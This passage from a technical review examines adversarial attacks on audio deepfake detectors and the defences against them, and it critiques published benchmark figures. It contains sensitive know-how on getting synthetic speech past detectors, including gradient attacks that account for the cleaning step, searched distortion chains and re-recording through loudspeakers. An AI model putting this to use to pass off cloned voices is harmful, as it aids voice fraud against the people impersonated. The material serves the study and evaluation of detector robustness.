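The attack repeats this until the decision changes, then enlarges the total perturbation by a small percentage, called the overshoot, to push the recording just past the boundary.

Suppose the earlier linear detector, with 64,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, scores a fake 0.064 below the threshold. Before its overshoot, DeepFool changes every sample by 0.0001, which brings the score exactly to the threshold. PGD with ε = 0.001 changes every sample by ten times as much and brings the score to 0.576 above the threshold. Both attacks succeed, but DeepFool's perturbation is 20 dB quieter and PGD's fake gets a much higher score for being genuine.

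This difference affects the EER in a strange way. In the bell-curve model with an EER of 4%, suppose an attack moves every correctly classified recording it touches just past the threshold.

| Recordings attacked | Where their scores end up | EER | Attack success rate at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | Just above the threshold | 4% | 100% |
| Both classes | Each just on the wrong side | 100% | 100% |
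| Both classes, with a slight disturbance afterwards | Mixed together around the threshold | 52% | 50% |

In the top row, every altered fake gets past the deployed detector, but the EER does not change because a slightly higher threshold would reject them all again. In the bottom row, the scores differ only in their last decimal places, so rounding the samples when saving the file could change their order.

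An EER near 50% under Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool can therefore mean that the two classes have clustered at the decision boundary, while PGD's 87% means that the attack has pushed them well past each other. This explanation fits the benchmark's averages better than the results for individual datasets. Carlini–Wagner's EER was 20% on ASVspoof 2019 and 70% on ASVspoof 5, so its figure near 50% comes partly from averaging very different results. Uddin and colleagues also do not state whether they attacked only fakes or both classes.

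They also leave unclear which parameter they varied. They list c values of 0, 10, 25, 35 and 50 with κ fixed at 0, but call c the "confidence", which is the usual name for κ. If the values are c, nothing in the objective rewards changing the audio when c = 0. If they are κ, most of the runs were set to push the audio far beyond the decision boundary and should have behaved more like PGD.

### Unequal budgets

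A fair comparison of attacks allows each the same amount of distortion, which for FGSM and PGD only requires using the same ε. Liu and colleagues compared them this way in 2019, and PGD raised error rates more in all nine comparisons. In the newer benchmark, FGSM's largest ε was 0.2 and PGD's was 0.06, so larger changes do not explain why PGD raised error rates more. However, FGSM may have been less effective at its largest ε values, because a single large step can overshoot.

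FGSM's largest perturbation is much louder than typical speech, and PGD's is slightly louder than typical speech. Uddin and colleagues do not say whether each published error rate comes from one setting or an average over several, so it is unclear how much of FGSM's 62% error rate comes from perturbations a fraudster could use.

Random noise raised the EER from 30% to 47%, more than half of the way to FGSM's 62%, even though the strongest noise setting was a quarter as loud as FGSM's. In the linear model, noise is about 253 times less effective than an FGSM perturbation of the same loudness. Some of the settings were probably loud enough for even random noise to ruin detection.

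Uddin and colleagues measured sound quality, but mostly at the gentlest settings: ε = 0.001 for FGSM, 0.003 for PGD, a one-semitone pitch shift and the faintest noise. The exception was quantisation, which they tested at its harshest setting, 4 bits. The good quality scores are therefore weak evidence of how the versions that did the most damage sounded.

The scores also do not fit the stated budgets. If no sample changes by more than 0.001, the mean squared error cannot exceed 0.000001, but the published values for FGSM run from 0.0017 to 0.0098. They may come from spectrogram images or rescaled audio. The similarity measure reported with them, SSIM, was designed for images. By these figures, noise and quantisation distorted the audio less than any optimised attack on most datasets, which seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that optimised attacks preserve quality better.

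Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool produce a different perturbation size for each recording, so matching them to PGD also requires counting only the successes within a fixed budget. Suppose Carlini–Wagner gets four fakes past a detector using perturbations with L2 norms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. At a budget of 1.0, three of the four count as successes, so its attack success rate is 75%. That rate can be compared with the success rate of energy-limited PGD at the same budget. The benchmark does not include this comparison, so its results don't establish whether Carlini–Wagner is weaker than PGD or only uses smaller perturbations.

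The spectrogram results do not support any ranking of the attacks. The published average EERs under the four optimised attacks lie between 57% and 62%, but many of the entries in those averages are impossible. Under Carlini–Wagner, one detector has an AUC of 0.57 and an EER of 21%, although the AUC–EER bound requires an AUC of at least 0.62 at that EER. More than a dozen other entries for the optimised attacks also break the bound. On ASVspoof 5, each of the six detectors has exactly the same AUC and EER under FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which four separate experiments are very unlikely to produce. One detector's results also nearly duplicate the column averages.

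The raw-audio tables are more coherent, but one detector is listed with an AUC of 0.98 and an EER of 21% on unattacked ASVspoof 2019 speech, and an EER of 21% limits the AUC to at most 0.96. PGD's lead is large and consistent enough that an error of this kind would not overturn it, but such an error could account for the gaps of a few points between Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and the simple distortions.

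### Simple distortions at acceptable quality

Sample-by-sample measures work badly for pitch shifts and echoes. Delaying a recording by a millisecond changes almost every sample, but nobody would hear a difference. Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, used a perceptual limit instead. They applied 18 distortions to WaveFake speech and focused on versions that scored at least 3 out of 5 on ViSQOL, which automatically estimates how good audio sounds compared with the original.

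Under that limit, noise was among the mildest distortions for most of the ten detectors. Pitch shifts of up to two semitones, speed changes and compression did much more harm. Audio with an echo delayed by a tenth of a second still had a ViSQOL score above 4, but the echo cut the accuracy of a wav2vec 2.0 detector from 98.7% to 55.8%. A detector built on Whisper, a speech recognition model, still reached 90% accuracy.

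In the benchmark by Uddin and colleagues, noise was the most damaging simple distortion. Loudness is the most likely reason the two studies disagree, since Uddin and colleagues' strongest noise was as loud as speech with an RMS of 0.05. The studies also used different datasets and detectors. The fakes in WaveFake, which Li and colleagues used, all imitate recordings of a single speaker, and nine of their ten detectors had an EER below 1.3% on clean audio, so their test conditions were unusually easy.

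Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) asked how often a random distortion would change a detector's decision in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*. They took 300 ASVspoof 5 recordings that a wav2vec 2.0–AASIST detector classified correctly and made thousands of randomly distorted copies of each. From the detector's outputs, they calculated an upper bound on the probability of error for each recording. A recording counts as certified if this bound is below a chosen limit and the estimate is reliable enough. The ranges below cover limits from 0.001% to 5%.

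| Distortion | Range | Recordings certified | Average bound on the error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | Cut-off at 2.5 to 3 kHz | 98–99% | 0.5% |
| High-pass filter | Cut-off at 0.5 to 1 kHz | 84–88% | 11% |
| Change of speed | 0.75 to 1.35 times | 81–89% | 4% |
| Pitch shift | Up to 6 semitones either way | 59–62% | 35% |
| Background noise | 15 to 30 dB below the speech | 34–46% | 10% |
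| Room responses | Recorded in real rooms | 8–11% | 25% |

The last two columns rank the distortions differently. Room responses have by far the lowest certified share, but pitch shifting has the highest average bound. The estimates for noise and room responses often failed the reliability requirement. A recording whose estimate fails goes uncertified even if the detector is not vulnerable, so an 8% certified share does not mean that the detector fails on the other 92%.

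The certified share also depended on the range of settings. For band-pass filtering, it was at most 2% over a wide range and about 95% over a narrow one. The detector was trained on all of these distortions, some in milder form, so a detector trained without them might do worse.

These certificates cover random choices, but an attacker can search for a setting that works. If one setting in a hundred fools the detector, a random distortion fails 99% of the time, but a search finds a successful one after about a hundred attempts on average. *Proteus* searches this way. In its published examples, the most powerful first step was reverberation or echo, which on its own shifted a genuine recording's score by 0.78 or 0.77.

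### When the attacker cannot see the detector

PGD is no longer the strongest attack when the attacker has to prepare the audio on other models. In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, the study of fake singing, Carlini–Wagner had an average attack success rate of 75.8% across the 24 hidden detectors, compared with 49% for PGD and 46% for its momentum version. Carlini–Wagner beat PGD on 23 of the 24 detectors.

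Carlini–Wagner's better transfer is surprising if the attack stops at the surrogate's boundary, since a fake that barely fools one detector has little margin for fooling another. The perturbation budget may explain the result. PGD used the study's own limit of ε = 0.01, whereas Carlini–Wagner kept settings from earlier audio research, with κ = 0 and a heavy weight of c = 100 on crossing the boundary. The study does not report how loud each attack's perturbation was. Its results show that the white-box ranking of attacks need not hold when they are transferred to another detector, but not that Carlini–Wagner transfers better at equal loudness.

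The gap between white-box and transferred attacks is often larger than the gap between methods. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) used a PGD-style attack on the waveform with ε = 0.001, which got at least 99.99% of fakes past each of three surrogate detectors. Fakes altered the same way got past systems not used to build the attack 7% to 43% of the time. These systems combined a countermeasure with a speaker verifier and were trained on different recordings. Unaltered fakes succeeded 1% to 4% of the time.

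Raising the perturbation budget ε from 0.001 to 0.007 increased the attack success rate in three of the six pairings and reduced it in the other three, in one case from 22.7% to 2.0%. The larger perturbation may have overfitted to the surrogate or made the voice less recognizable to the verifier, but the combined figure does not separate these effects.

The same paper reports an attack that calculated its perturbation from a speaker verifier alone, with no surrogate countermeasure. At ε = 0.005, it got 93.4% of fakes past a system with a squeeze-and-excitation detector but only 3.4% past one with the larger LCNN.

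Attackers who lack the target's gradient can also search for an attack by querying the target. The searches described earlier had high success rates, but they used different budgets and often exploited a weakness such as the silence shortcut. No study here compares a query attack, a transferred attack and PGD on the same speech detector under the same distortion limit.

### Phone lines, loudspeakers and rooms

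A perturbation that works inside the computer must still work when it reaches the detector. *Practical Attacks* measured the first loss along the way, which occurs when an attacker converts an altered spectrogram back into sound.

*Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* reports that a white-box attack with ε = 1 on the smaller LCNN succeeded 99.6% of the time when the altered spectrogram went straight into the network, but 49.0% of the time after conversion to audio. At ε = 20, the success rate fell from 100% before conversion to 1.9% after it.

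The paper also reports results for waveform attacks sent over the internet using Opus, a speech codec common in online calls, with 2% of the data packets dropped. Transmission weakened the perturbations, but at ε = 0.007, between 10% and 37% of the altered fakes still got past the combined systems, compared with 2% to 8% of unaltered ones. These results date from 2021 and come from small spectrogram networks.

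Playing a file through a loudspeaker and re-recording it changes the sound more. The loudspeaker, room and microphone together act as a filter that spreads each sample's energy over many later samples. This disturbs a PGD perturbation, which depends on a precise pattern of signs. Kamel and colleagues therefore rate adversarial perturbations as less mature threats than ordinary deepfakes, which don't need such precision.

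However, playback can help the attacker even without a perturbation. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) re-recorded genuine speech and fakes from four text-to-speech models, in six languages, through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The table gives the EERs of six public detectors before and after re-recording.

| Detector | Original files | Re-recorded |
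|---|---|---|
| Whisper-based detector | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Raw PC-DARTS | 32.1% | 43.9% |
| RawNet2 | 25.9% | 43.1% |
| RawGAT-ST | 19.8% | 40.2% |
| TCM-ADD | 13.3% | 37.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0–AASIST | 10.6% | 24.8% |

Müller and colleagues then retrained the best design on five other datasets. The strongest version's EER rose from 4.7% on the original files to 18.2% on the re-recordings. The effect was larger at its fixed threshold, where it accepted about 9% of the original fakes and 45% of the re-recorded ones, averaged over the four synthesisers. It rejected 1.7% of genuine speech before re-recording and 2.3% afterwards, so nearly all the new errors were fakes accepted as genuine.

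Adding noise 15 to 40 dB below the speech did not reproduce the effect; accuracy on each synthesiser changed by no more than about three percentage points. The room and equipment seem to remove traces of synthesis that noise leaves in place. Retraining with room responses from the same dataset lowered the EER on re-recorded speech to about 11%, but the detector still accepted roughly 32% of the re-recorded fakes. It might do worse on recordings from rooms it had not trained on.

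The direction of the errors depends on the detector. *Proteus* found that reverberation made genuine speech look fake to a commercial detector, while playback made fakes look genuine to the retrained wav2vec 2.0 model. Müller and colleagues suggest one reason is that fakes in some older datasets have poorer sound quality than the genuine speech, so a network can learn to treat any poor recording as fake. Such a detector rejects everything played through a loudspeaker, which stops fraudsters but also shuts out genuine speakers whose recordings sound similar.

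Müller and colleagues did not replay PGD or Carlini–Wagner audio. An experiment that does so should also replay the same fakes without a perturbation, as a control. If 45% of perturbed fakes got past their retrained detector after playback, the perturbation would have contributed nothing.

### The families side by side

The results in the table come from different detectors, datasets and budgets, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable. Only the rows that cite Uddin and colleagues use the same detectors, and even those have different budgets.

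| Family | Access to the target | Measured effect | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Parameters and gradients | Average EER from 30% to 62% on raw-audio detectors (Uddin and colleagues) | The largest perturbations were louder than typical speech |
| PGD | Parameters and gradients | Average EER from 30% to 87% on the same detectors (Uddin and colleagues) | Playback can destroy the perturbation |
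| Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool | Parameters and gradients | Average EER from 30% to about 49% and 45% (Uddin and colleagues) | They minimise the change, which the EER does not measure |
| Transfer from surrogates | None | Attack success rates of 49% for PGD and 76% for Carlini–Wagner on fake singing (*Escaping the Linearity Trap*) | Budgets may differ, and a poor surrogate can bring success close to zero |
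| Learned filters | Gradients during training, none afterwards | AASIST's EER from 8% to 52% on one ASVspoof 5 attack filtered with Malafide | The filter damaged both the sound and the imitation of the voice |
| Query-based search | Scores or decisions | Average attack success rate of 82% for SiFDetectCracker on four detectors | Much of the effect may come from the silence shortcut |
| Simple distortions | None | Average EER from 30% to between 42% and 47% (Uddin and colleagues) | The order changes with strength, and filtering improved some detectors |
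| Playback and re-recording | None | EER from 10.6% to 24.8% on the best public detector tested (Müller and colleagues) | Some detectors reject re-recorded speech of both kinds |

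## Defences and what they recover

Retraining a detector on attacked audio can undo most of the harm from the attacks used in the retraining. In one study, it cut a light convolutional network's average EER under white-box attack from 79% to 12%, but raised the EER on unattacked recordings from 2.3% to 8.8%. Other defences require no retraining because they clean each recording before the detector scores it, but an attacker who knows about the cleaning can design attacks that account for it.

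### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small on the training recordings. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst version of each recording that an attacker could produce within the budget:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. Wu and colleagues first train on clean recordings and then repeat this step:

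1. Take a batch of training recordings with their true labels.
2. Hold the detector's parameters fixed and run PGD on each recording.
3. Keep the true labels, so that an altered fake still counts as spoofed.
4. Compute the loss on the altered recordings and adjust the parameters slightly to lower it.

During adversarial training, the perturbations for each batch are computed against the latest version of the detector, so they change as the detector does. With ten PGD steps, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

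Adversarial training can make a detector less accurate on unattacked audio. Suppose a synthesiser leaves a faint trace that changes every sample by 0.0005 in a fixed pattern. An attacker with ε = 0.001 can cancel the trace and add an equally strong opposite one. Adversarial training at that ε therefore teaches a linear detector to ignore the trace, even though it is a useful cue when there is no attack.

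Wu and colleagues tested SENet and a network modelled on the image classifier VGG against ten steps of PGD at ε = 5 on log power spectrograms. Adversarial training raised SENet's accuracy on attacked audio from 48.32% to 92.40% and VGG's from 37.06% to 98.60%. Accuracy on clean audio fell from 99.97% to 99.75% for SENet and did not change for VGG.

These are accuracies on the ASVspoof 2019 development set, which contains the same spoofing methods as the training set. About nine in ten of its recordings are fakes, so a detector that labelled everything as spoofed would be about 90% accurate with or without an attack. If all of the retrained SENet's errors were on genuine speech, it would be rejecting about three quarters of that speech. The retrained VGG is more accurate and could be rejecting at most about 14%. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they ran PGD again on the retrained networks.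 Reusing the adversarial audio made before retraining would be a transfer attack, which is usually weaker.

### Training on several attacks

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, Kawa, Plata and Syga trained LCNN on FGSM, energy-limited PGD and FAB attacks. FAB, like DeepFool, looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. At each training step, they either applied one of the attacks or left the audio unaltered. Options that had recently produced a high loss were more likely to be used, but the chance of unaltered audio never fell below one in six. They started from an already trained network because training from scratch had trouble converging.

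The table gives LCNN's EER, averaged over the attack strengths tested. The transfer rows also average over the three kinds of attack.

| Test audio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| White-box FGSM | 76.3% | 10.7% |
| White-box PGD | 96.7% | 15.4% |
| White-box FAB | 63.1% | 11.1% |
| Transfer from SpecRNet | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| Transfer from RawNet3 | 5.7% | 9.6% |

The retrained detector is much better against an attacker with full access but worse against a weak one. Attacks prepared on RawNet3 had barely affected the original LCNN, so the loss of accuracy on ordinary speech outweighed the added protection. Averaged over both surrogates, EER fell only from 12.8% to 11.3%.

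After retraining, LCNN's average EER was 15.2% on FGSM audio prepared on SpecRNet and 10.7% on FGSM audio prepared with LCNN's own gradient. An attacker who has LCNN's parameters can also use SpecRNet, so the white-box figure of 10.7% understates what that attacker could do. This pattern is a common sign of gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the weakness.

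Kawa and colleagues label the results after retraining as white-box, which implies that they recomputed the attacks on the new network. But they tested it with the same three kinds of attack they had used in training, and ran PGD for only ten steps, whereas the purification study used 100 on another detector, RawGAT-ST. More steps or several starting points might have raised the 15.4%.

### Uddin and colleagues' retrained detectors

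Uddin and colleagues retrained four of their twelve detectors on attacked audio with randomly chosen attack settings. They picked two raw-audio and two spectrogram detectors because these had performed best, so the retrained detectors should be compared with the same four before the attack.

| Detectors | Clean audio, original detectors | Attacked audio, retrained detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Two raw-audio | AUC 0.81, EER 24% | AUC 0.76, EER 28% |
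| Two spectrogram | AUC 0.89, EER 17% | AUC 0.83, EER 18% |

The two retrained detectors seem to have a lower EER under attack than the 30% that all six raw-audio detectors average on clean audio.

Before retraining, the two raw-audio detectors had an average EER of just under 40% across the eight attacks. If the retrained figure weights the attacks equally, retraining reversed roughly two thirds of the increase in EER that the attacks caused. No similar estimate is possible for the spectrogram detectors, because their results under attack include the impossible AUC and EER pairs noted earlier.

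The spectrogram detectors' average of 18% also combines large increases and decreases in error. On ASVspoof 2021 speech, their EERs were 11% and 12% after retraining, compared with 25% and 26% on clean audio before retraining. On WaveFake, which was not in the training data, they were 25% and 30%, compared with 4% and 8%. The retrained detectors seem to have improved on familiar datasets and worsened on an unfamiliar one. Uddin and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the attacks after retraining, and they do not separately report the retrained detectors' error rates on clean audio.

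### Cleaning the audio first

Wu and colleagues also tried spatial smoothing, which replaces each spectrogram cell with a value computed from its neighbourhood. A mean filter uses the average, a median filter uses the middle value, and a Gaussian filter uses an average that gives closer cells more weight. The table shows percentage accuracy on attacked audio.

| Filter | SENet | SENet, adversarially trained | VGG | VGG, adversarially trained |
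|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.32 | 92.40 | 37.06 | 98.60 |
| Median | 82.00 | 93.74 | 92.72 | 98.96 |
| Mean | 82.39 | 93.76 | 93.95 | 99.24 |
| Gaussian | 78.93 | 83.72 | 84.39 | 87.22 |

Smoothing greatly helped the original networks, but the Gaussian filter made the retrained ones worse. The retrained networks already resisted most of the perturbation, so the filter probably removed cues they relied on. Wu and colleagues do not report accuracy on smoothed clean speech, which would have shown this loss directly.

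In *On the Defense of Spoofing Countermeasures Against Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen-Vu, Doan and colleagues (2023) tried to defend against FGSM and PGD by filtering the audio. They used a band-pass filter, which keeps only a middle range of frequencies, and a wavelet denoiser called VisuShrink.

A band-pass filter removes little of a perturbation that is spread evenly across all frequencies. Audio sampled at 16,000 Hz contains frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. A filter that keeps 300 to 5,000 Hz, a range that earlier work used to protect speech recognisers, would leave 59% of such a perturbation's energy, a reduction of only 2.3 dB. The filter helps more if the perturbation relies on frequencies outside that range, but it also removes any traces of synthesis there.

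VisuShrink splits the recording into short wave-like components at several scales and sets the weak ones to zero. Its usual threshold is:

threshold = σ · √(2 ln n)

Here σ is the estimated noise level and n is the number of samples. For a four-second recording of 64,000 samples, the threshold is about 4.7 times the noise level. Thresholding removes nearly all of a noise-like perturbation in a pause, but during loud speech many components exceed the threshold and keep the perturbation. It can also remove faint traces of synthesis.

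Cleaning tools made for other purposes carry the same risk. Wang, Zeng and colleagues put a pre-trained speech enhancement model in front of a detector to help with noisy audio, and found that separate denoising could distort the traces of synthesis and reduce detection performance. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* notes that researchers have mostly used diffusion models, which can clean audio by adding noise and then removing it, to protect speech recognisers, which need only intelligible words. The paper's method uses the detector to decide how strongly to clean each recording.

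### Attackers who include the cleaning step

An operator can apply a cleaning function h before the detector. An attacker who ignores h maximises s(x + δ), but the system computes s(h(x + δ)). An attacker who knows h can use the chain rule to get the gradient of the whole system and use that in PGD instead.

The earlier linear detector illustrates how much this matters. Suppose its 64,000 weights of size 0.01 have random signs, and the operator replaces each sample with the average of a window centred on it. The table shows how much an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.001 then raises a fake's score.

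| Smoothing window | Attacker ignores the filter | Attacker includes the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 3 samples | 0.213 | 0.320 |
| 9 samples | 0.071 | 0.175 |

With a nine-sample window, the filter seems to remove 89% of the attack's effect, but an attacker who accounts for the filter can restore the effect to 27% of its original size. This reduction does not necessarily make the detector safer. If the traces of synthesis have as fine a pattern as the detector's weights, the filter reduces them to 11% of their original strength, which leaves the attack stronger relative to those traces than it was without the filter.

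Median filters and wavelet thresholds are harder to differentiate because many small changes to their input leave the output unchanged. An attacker can compute gradients through a smooth approximation of the cleaning step, and can average them over several runs if the cleaning involves random noise.

Wu and colleagues state that their smoothing result assumes the attacker does not know about the filter. The Ecosyste.ms page *advdefensecm*, which catalogues the code by Nguyen-Vu and colleagues, describes attacks and filters but no attack optimised through a filter.

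*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) reports such a test on a speaker verifier rather than a countermeasure. The attack ran 50 steps of MI-FGSM, the momentum version of PGD, through each defence. The last column gives the verifier's EER on the same audio with no defence.

| Defence | EER with the defence | EER on the same audio without it |
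|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.35% |
| Random noise | 41.60% | 2.40% |
| Noise predictor, Gaussian version | 53.30% | 1.20% |
| Noise predictor, diffusion version | 11.15% | 14.60% |
| AudioPure, a diffusion purifier | 10.40% | 8.60% |
| Diffusion noise predictor and AudioPure | 11.95% | 14.60% |

Audio optimised through the random-noise defence badly fooled the defended verifier but hardly affected the undefended one. Testing a defence only with audio made for the undefended system could therefore miss most of the defence's weakness. The diffusion defences did much better, but their low EERs may mean either that the purifiers remove the perturbation or that their gradients are too noisy for this attack to follow. Combining two purifiers worked no better than using either alone.

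The same paper also uses purification to detect attacks. It compares the verifier's score before and after cleaning and treats a large difference as a sign of tampering. With most of the purifiers, this detected most PGD audio, but an attacker could try to keep the difference small by adding its size to the loss.

### Retraining on failures found by a search

Resemble AI takes the most damaging chains of audio processing that *Proteus* finds, applies them to both genuine and fake recordings, adds the results to the training data, and searches again on the updated detector. The repeated search is a kind of adaptive test, because it is run against the defended model.

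The paper gives no error rates from before and after retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Because the published run mainly exposed errors on genuine speech, retraining should mostly reduce misses. Each search also needs recordings that were not used in retraining. Otherwise, the detector might pass only because it has learned the ones that were.

*DeePen* (2025), the manual testing method that preceded Proteus, tested whether such retraining carries over to other kinds of processing. It retrained a wav2vec 2.0 detector on one, several or all of 17 signal-processing attacks. Training on a single attack sometimes also helped against seemingly unrelated ones. This is encouraging for everyday distortions, but none of these attacks uses the detector's gradient, as FGSM and PGD do.

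### Bounds on the chance of an error

Kushnir and colleagues calculated their error bounds for random distortions with a method called PV-VASM, which leaves the detector unchanged.

Let Z be the probability that the detector gives the correct class after a random change. The detector makes an error when Z falls below ½. For any negative number t:

P(Z < ½) ≤ e^(−t/2) · E[e^(tZ)]

This holds because e^(t(Z − ½)) is greater than 1 whenever Z is below ½ and is never negative. The right-hand side is an average, so the method estimates it by sampling. It draws k batches of n random changes, computes the average for each batch, takes the largest, and divides it by a safety factor δ below 1. The chance that this result is still too low is at most:

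(1 + n(1 − δ)² / c²)^(−k)

Here c measures how widely e^(tZ) varies relative to its mean. With n = 1,000, k = 20 and δ = 0.9, the chance is about 10⁻²¹ if c is 1, but about 0.1% if c is 5. Kushnir and colleagues normally require the chance to be below one in two million, so a recording on which the detector's output varies widely can fail.

The guarantee holds only if the changes are independent draws from the stated distribution and the method estimates c reliably from the same samples. The formula also assumes that t is fixed in advance, but the algorithm picks the t that gives the lowest bound on its samples, so the stated confidence is somewhat too high.

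The method can also bound the probability that a detector accepts a synthesiser's output as genuine when the synthesiser reads texts drawn mostly from a public speech corpus. The table shows the bounds for a wav2vec 2.0–AASIST detector before and after fine-tuning on a tenth of the generated recordings. Kushnir and colleagues computed both bounds on the other nine tenths.

| Synthesiser | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
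|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Silero | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| CosyVoice | 52.4% | 26.6% |
| F5-TTS | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| ElevenLabs | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| Finevoice | 14.5% | 7.2% |

These are upper bounds, and the true acceptance rates may be much lower. For Silero, ElevenLabs and Finevoice, the safety factor of 0.5 alone doubles the bound. After fine-tuning, only the F5-TTS bound still meets the required confidence. For the rest, the chance that sampling made the bound too low ranges from about one in a million to 0.4%.

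Results for cloned voices depend heavily on the training data. After fine-tuning, the average bound fell from 1.5% to 0.8% for XTTS-v2, whose output was already in the original training set, and from 42% to 35% for F5-TTS.

Like the certificates for random distortions, these bounds do not cover inputs found by deliberate search. For example, a bound for randomly drawn texts would not apply to texts chosen to fool the detector, as in *FoeGlass*.

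### Adversarially trained workflows

*Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) adapts adversarial training to a group of detectors. Its system, ROGUE, uses a large language model to choose which detectors to run on a recording, in what order, and when to stop. During training, a second component distorts the audio and learns to favour the distortions that cause the most errors. The maximisation is therefore over a set of 15 distortions, including compression, pitch shifts and noise, instead of over every δ within a budget.

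ROGUE averaged 91% accuracy on distorted WaveFake speech, compared with 87% to 89% for four single detectors and 88% for the same kind of workflow without adversarial training. Nearly all of the three-point gain over that workflow came from five distortions (Opus, the neural codec EnCodec, pitch shifting, time stretching and quantisation), on which average accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. EnCodec remained the hardest at 67%, where guessing would score about 50% because the test set had equal numbers of genuine and fake recordings.

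On eight datasets without added distortion, however, ROGUE was less accurate than the two best single detectors, averaging 95% against their 97%. The paper reports ROGUE's average accuracy over all distortions as 91% in one table and 95% in another, without explaining the difference.

Li and colleagues tested no gradient attacks, and they acknowledge that their distortions may not cover adversarial manipulation. The workflow could also give an attacker a new target, because it runs lightweight detectors first and can stop early when their confidence is high. A fake that a lightweight detector scores as genuine with high confidence might never reach the stronger detectors.

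### Clean speech, new attacks and old thresholds

For a voice login, a defence's added errors on ordinary speech can outweigh its benefit, because they occur whether or not anyone attacks the system. With the threshold set at the EER point before and after retraining, the LCNN that Kawa and colleagues retrained would wrongly reject about 880 of 10,000 genuine callers, up from about 230 before retraining.

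Protection also depends on which changes the training covers. Training for a budget of ε = 0.001 aims to cover every perturbation within that budget, including ones that no known attack produces. An echo or a Malafide filter changes many samples by far more than that, so there is little reason to expect this training to protect against either. Coverage matters for everyday distortions too. When Li and colleagues left EnCodec out of ROGUE's training, average accuracy under distortion fell from 74% to 68%, while leaving out quantisation made no difference.

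Retraining can also make the old threshold unsuitable. In the bell-curve model, LCNN's EER of 2.3% corresponds to average scores for genuine and fake speech that are 4.0 standard deviations apart, with the threshold 2.0 above the average fake. An EER of 8.8% corresponds to a gap of 2.7. If retraining lowers the scores of genuine speech but not those of fakes, and the operator keeps the old threshold, the detector rejects 24% of genuine speech, almost three times the new EER. The operator therefore has to reset the threshold after each round of retraining, which continues indefinitely with Proteus.

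### What a fair test reports

A fair test of a defence attacks the whole defended system, including any cleaning step, and recomputes the perturbations after retraining. It also includes adversarial audio made to fool other detectors. If this audio succeeds more often than a white-box attack, it shows that the detector's gradients are masked, as happened with LCNN. If PGD's success rate keeps rising with more steps or new starting points, the test still underestimates the detector's vulnerability.

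The budget must be the same before and after the defence, measured on the audio the attacker submits. Testing larger budgets also helps check that the attack works. An attacker who can change every sample without limit can turn any fake into a genuine recording, so an attack that still fails at a huge budget is probably broken.

The experimenter then sets a threshold for the defended detector on separate, unattacked recordings and keeps it for every test. Four error rates at that threshold describe most of what an operator needs to know:

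- misses on ordinary genuine speech, which show the cost to customers;
- false alarms on ordinary fakes, which show whether the defence has weakened normal detection;
- false alarms on attacked fakes, which show how many get through;
- misses on attacked genuine speech, if an attacker might want to discredit a real recording.

None of the detector defences described here is reported with all four. Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues report accuracy, which combines misses and false alarms. On Li and colleagues' balanced test set, an accuracy of 67% could mean that the detector accepts two thirds of the fakes or that it rejects two thirds of the genuine speech. Kawa and colleagues report EERs, and Uddin and colleagues report EERs and AUCs, so their results do not show how many fakes would pass at a threshold set before the attack.
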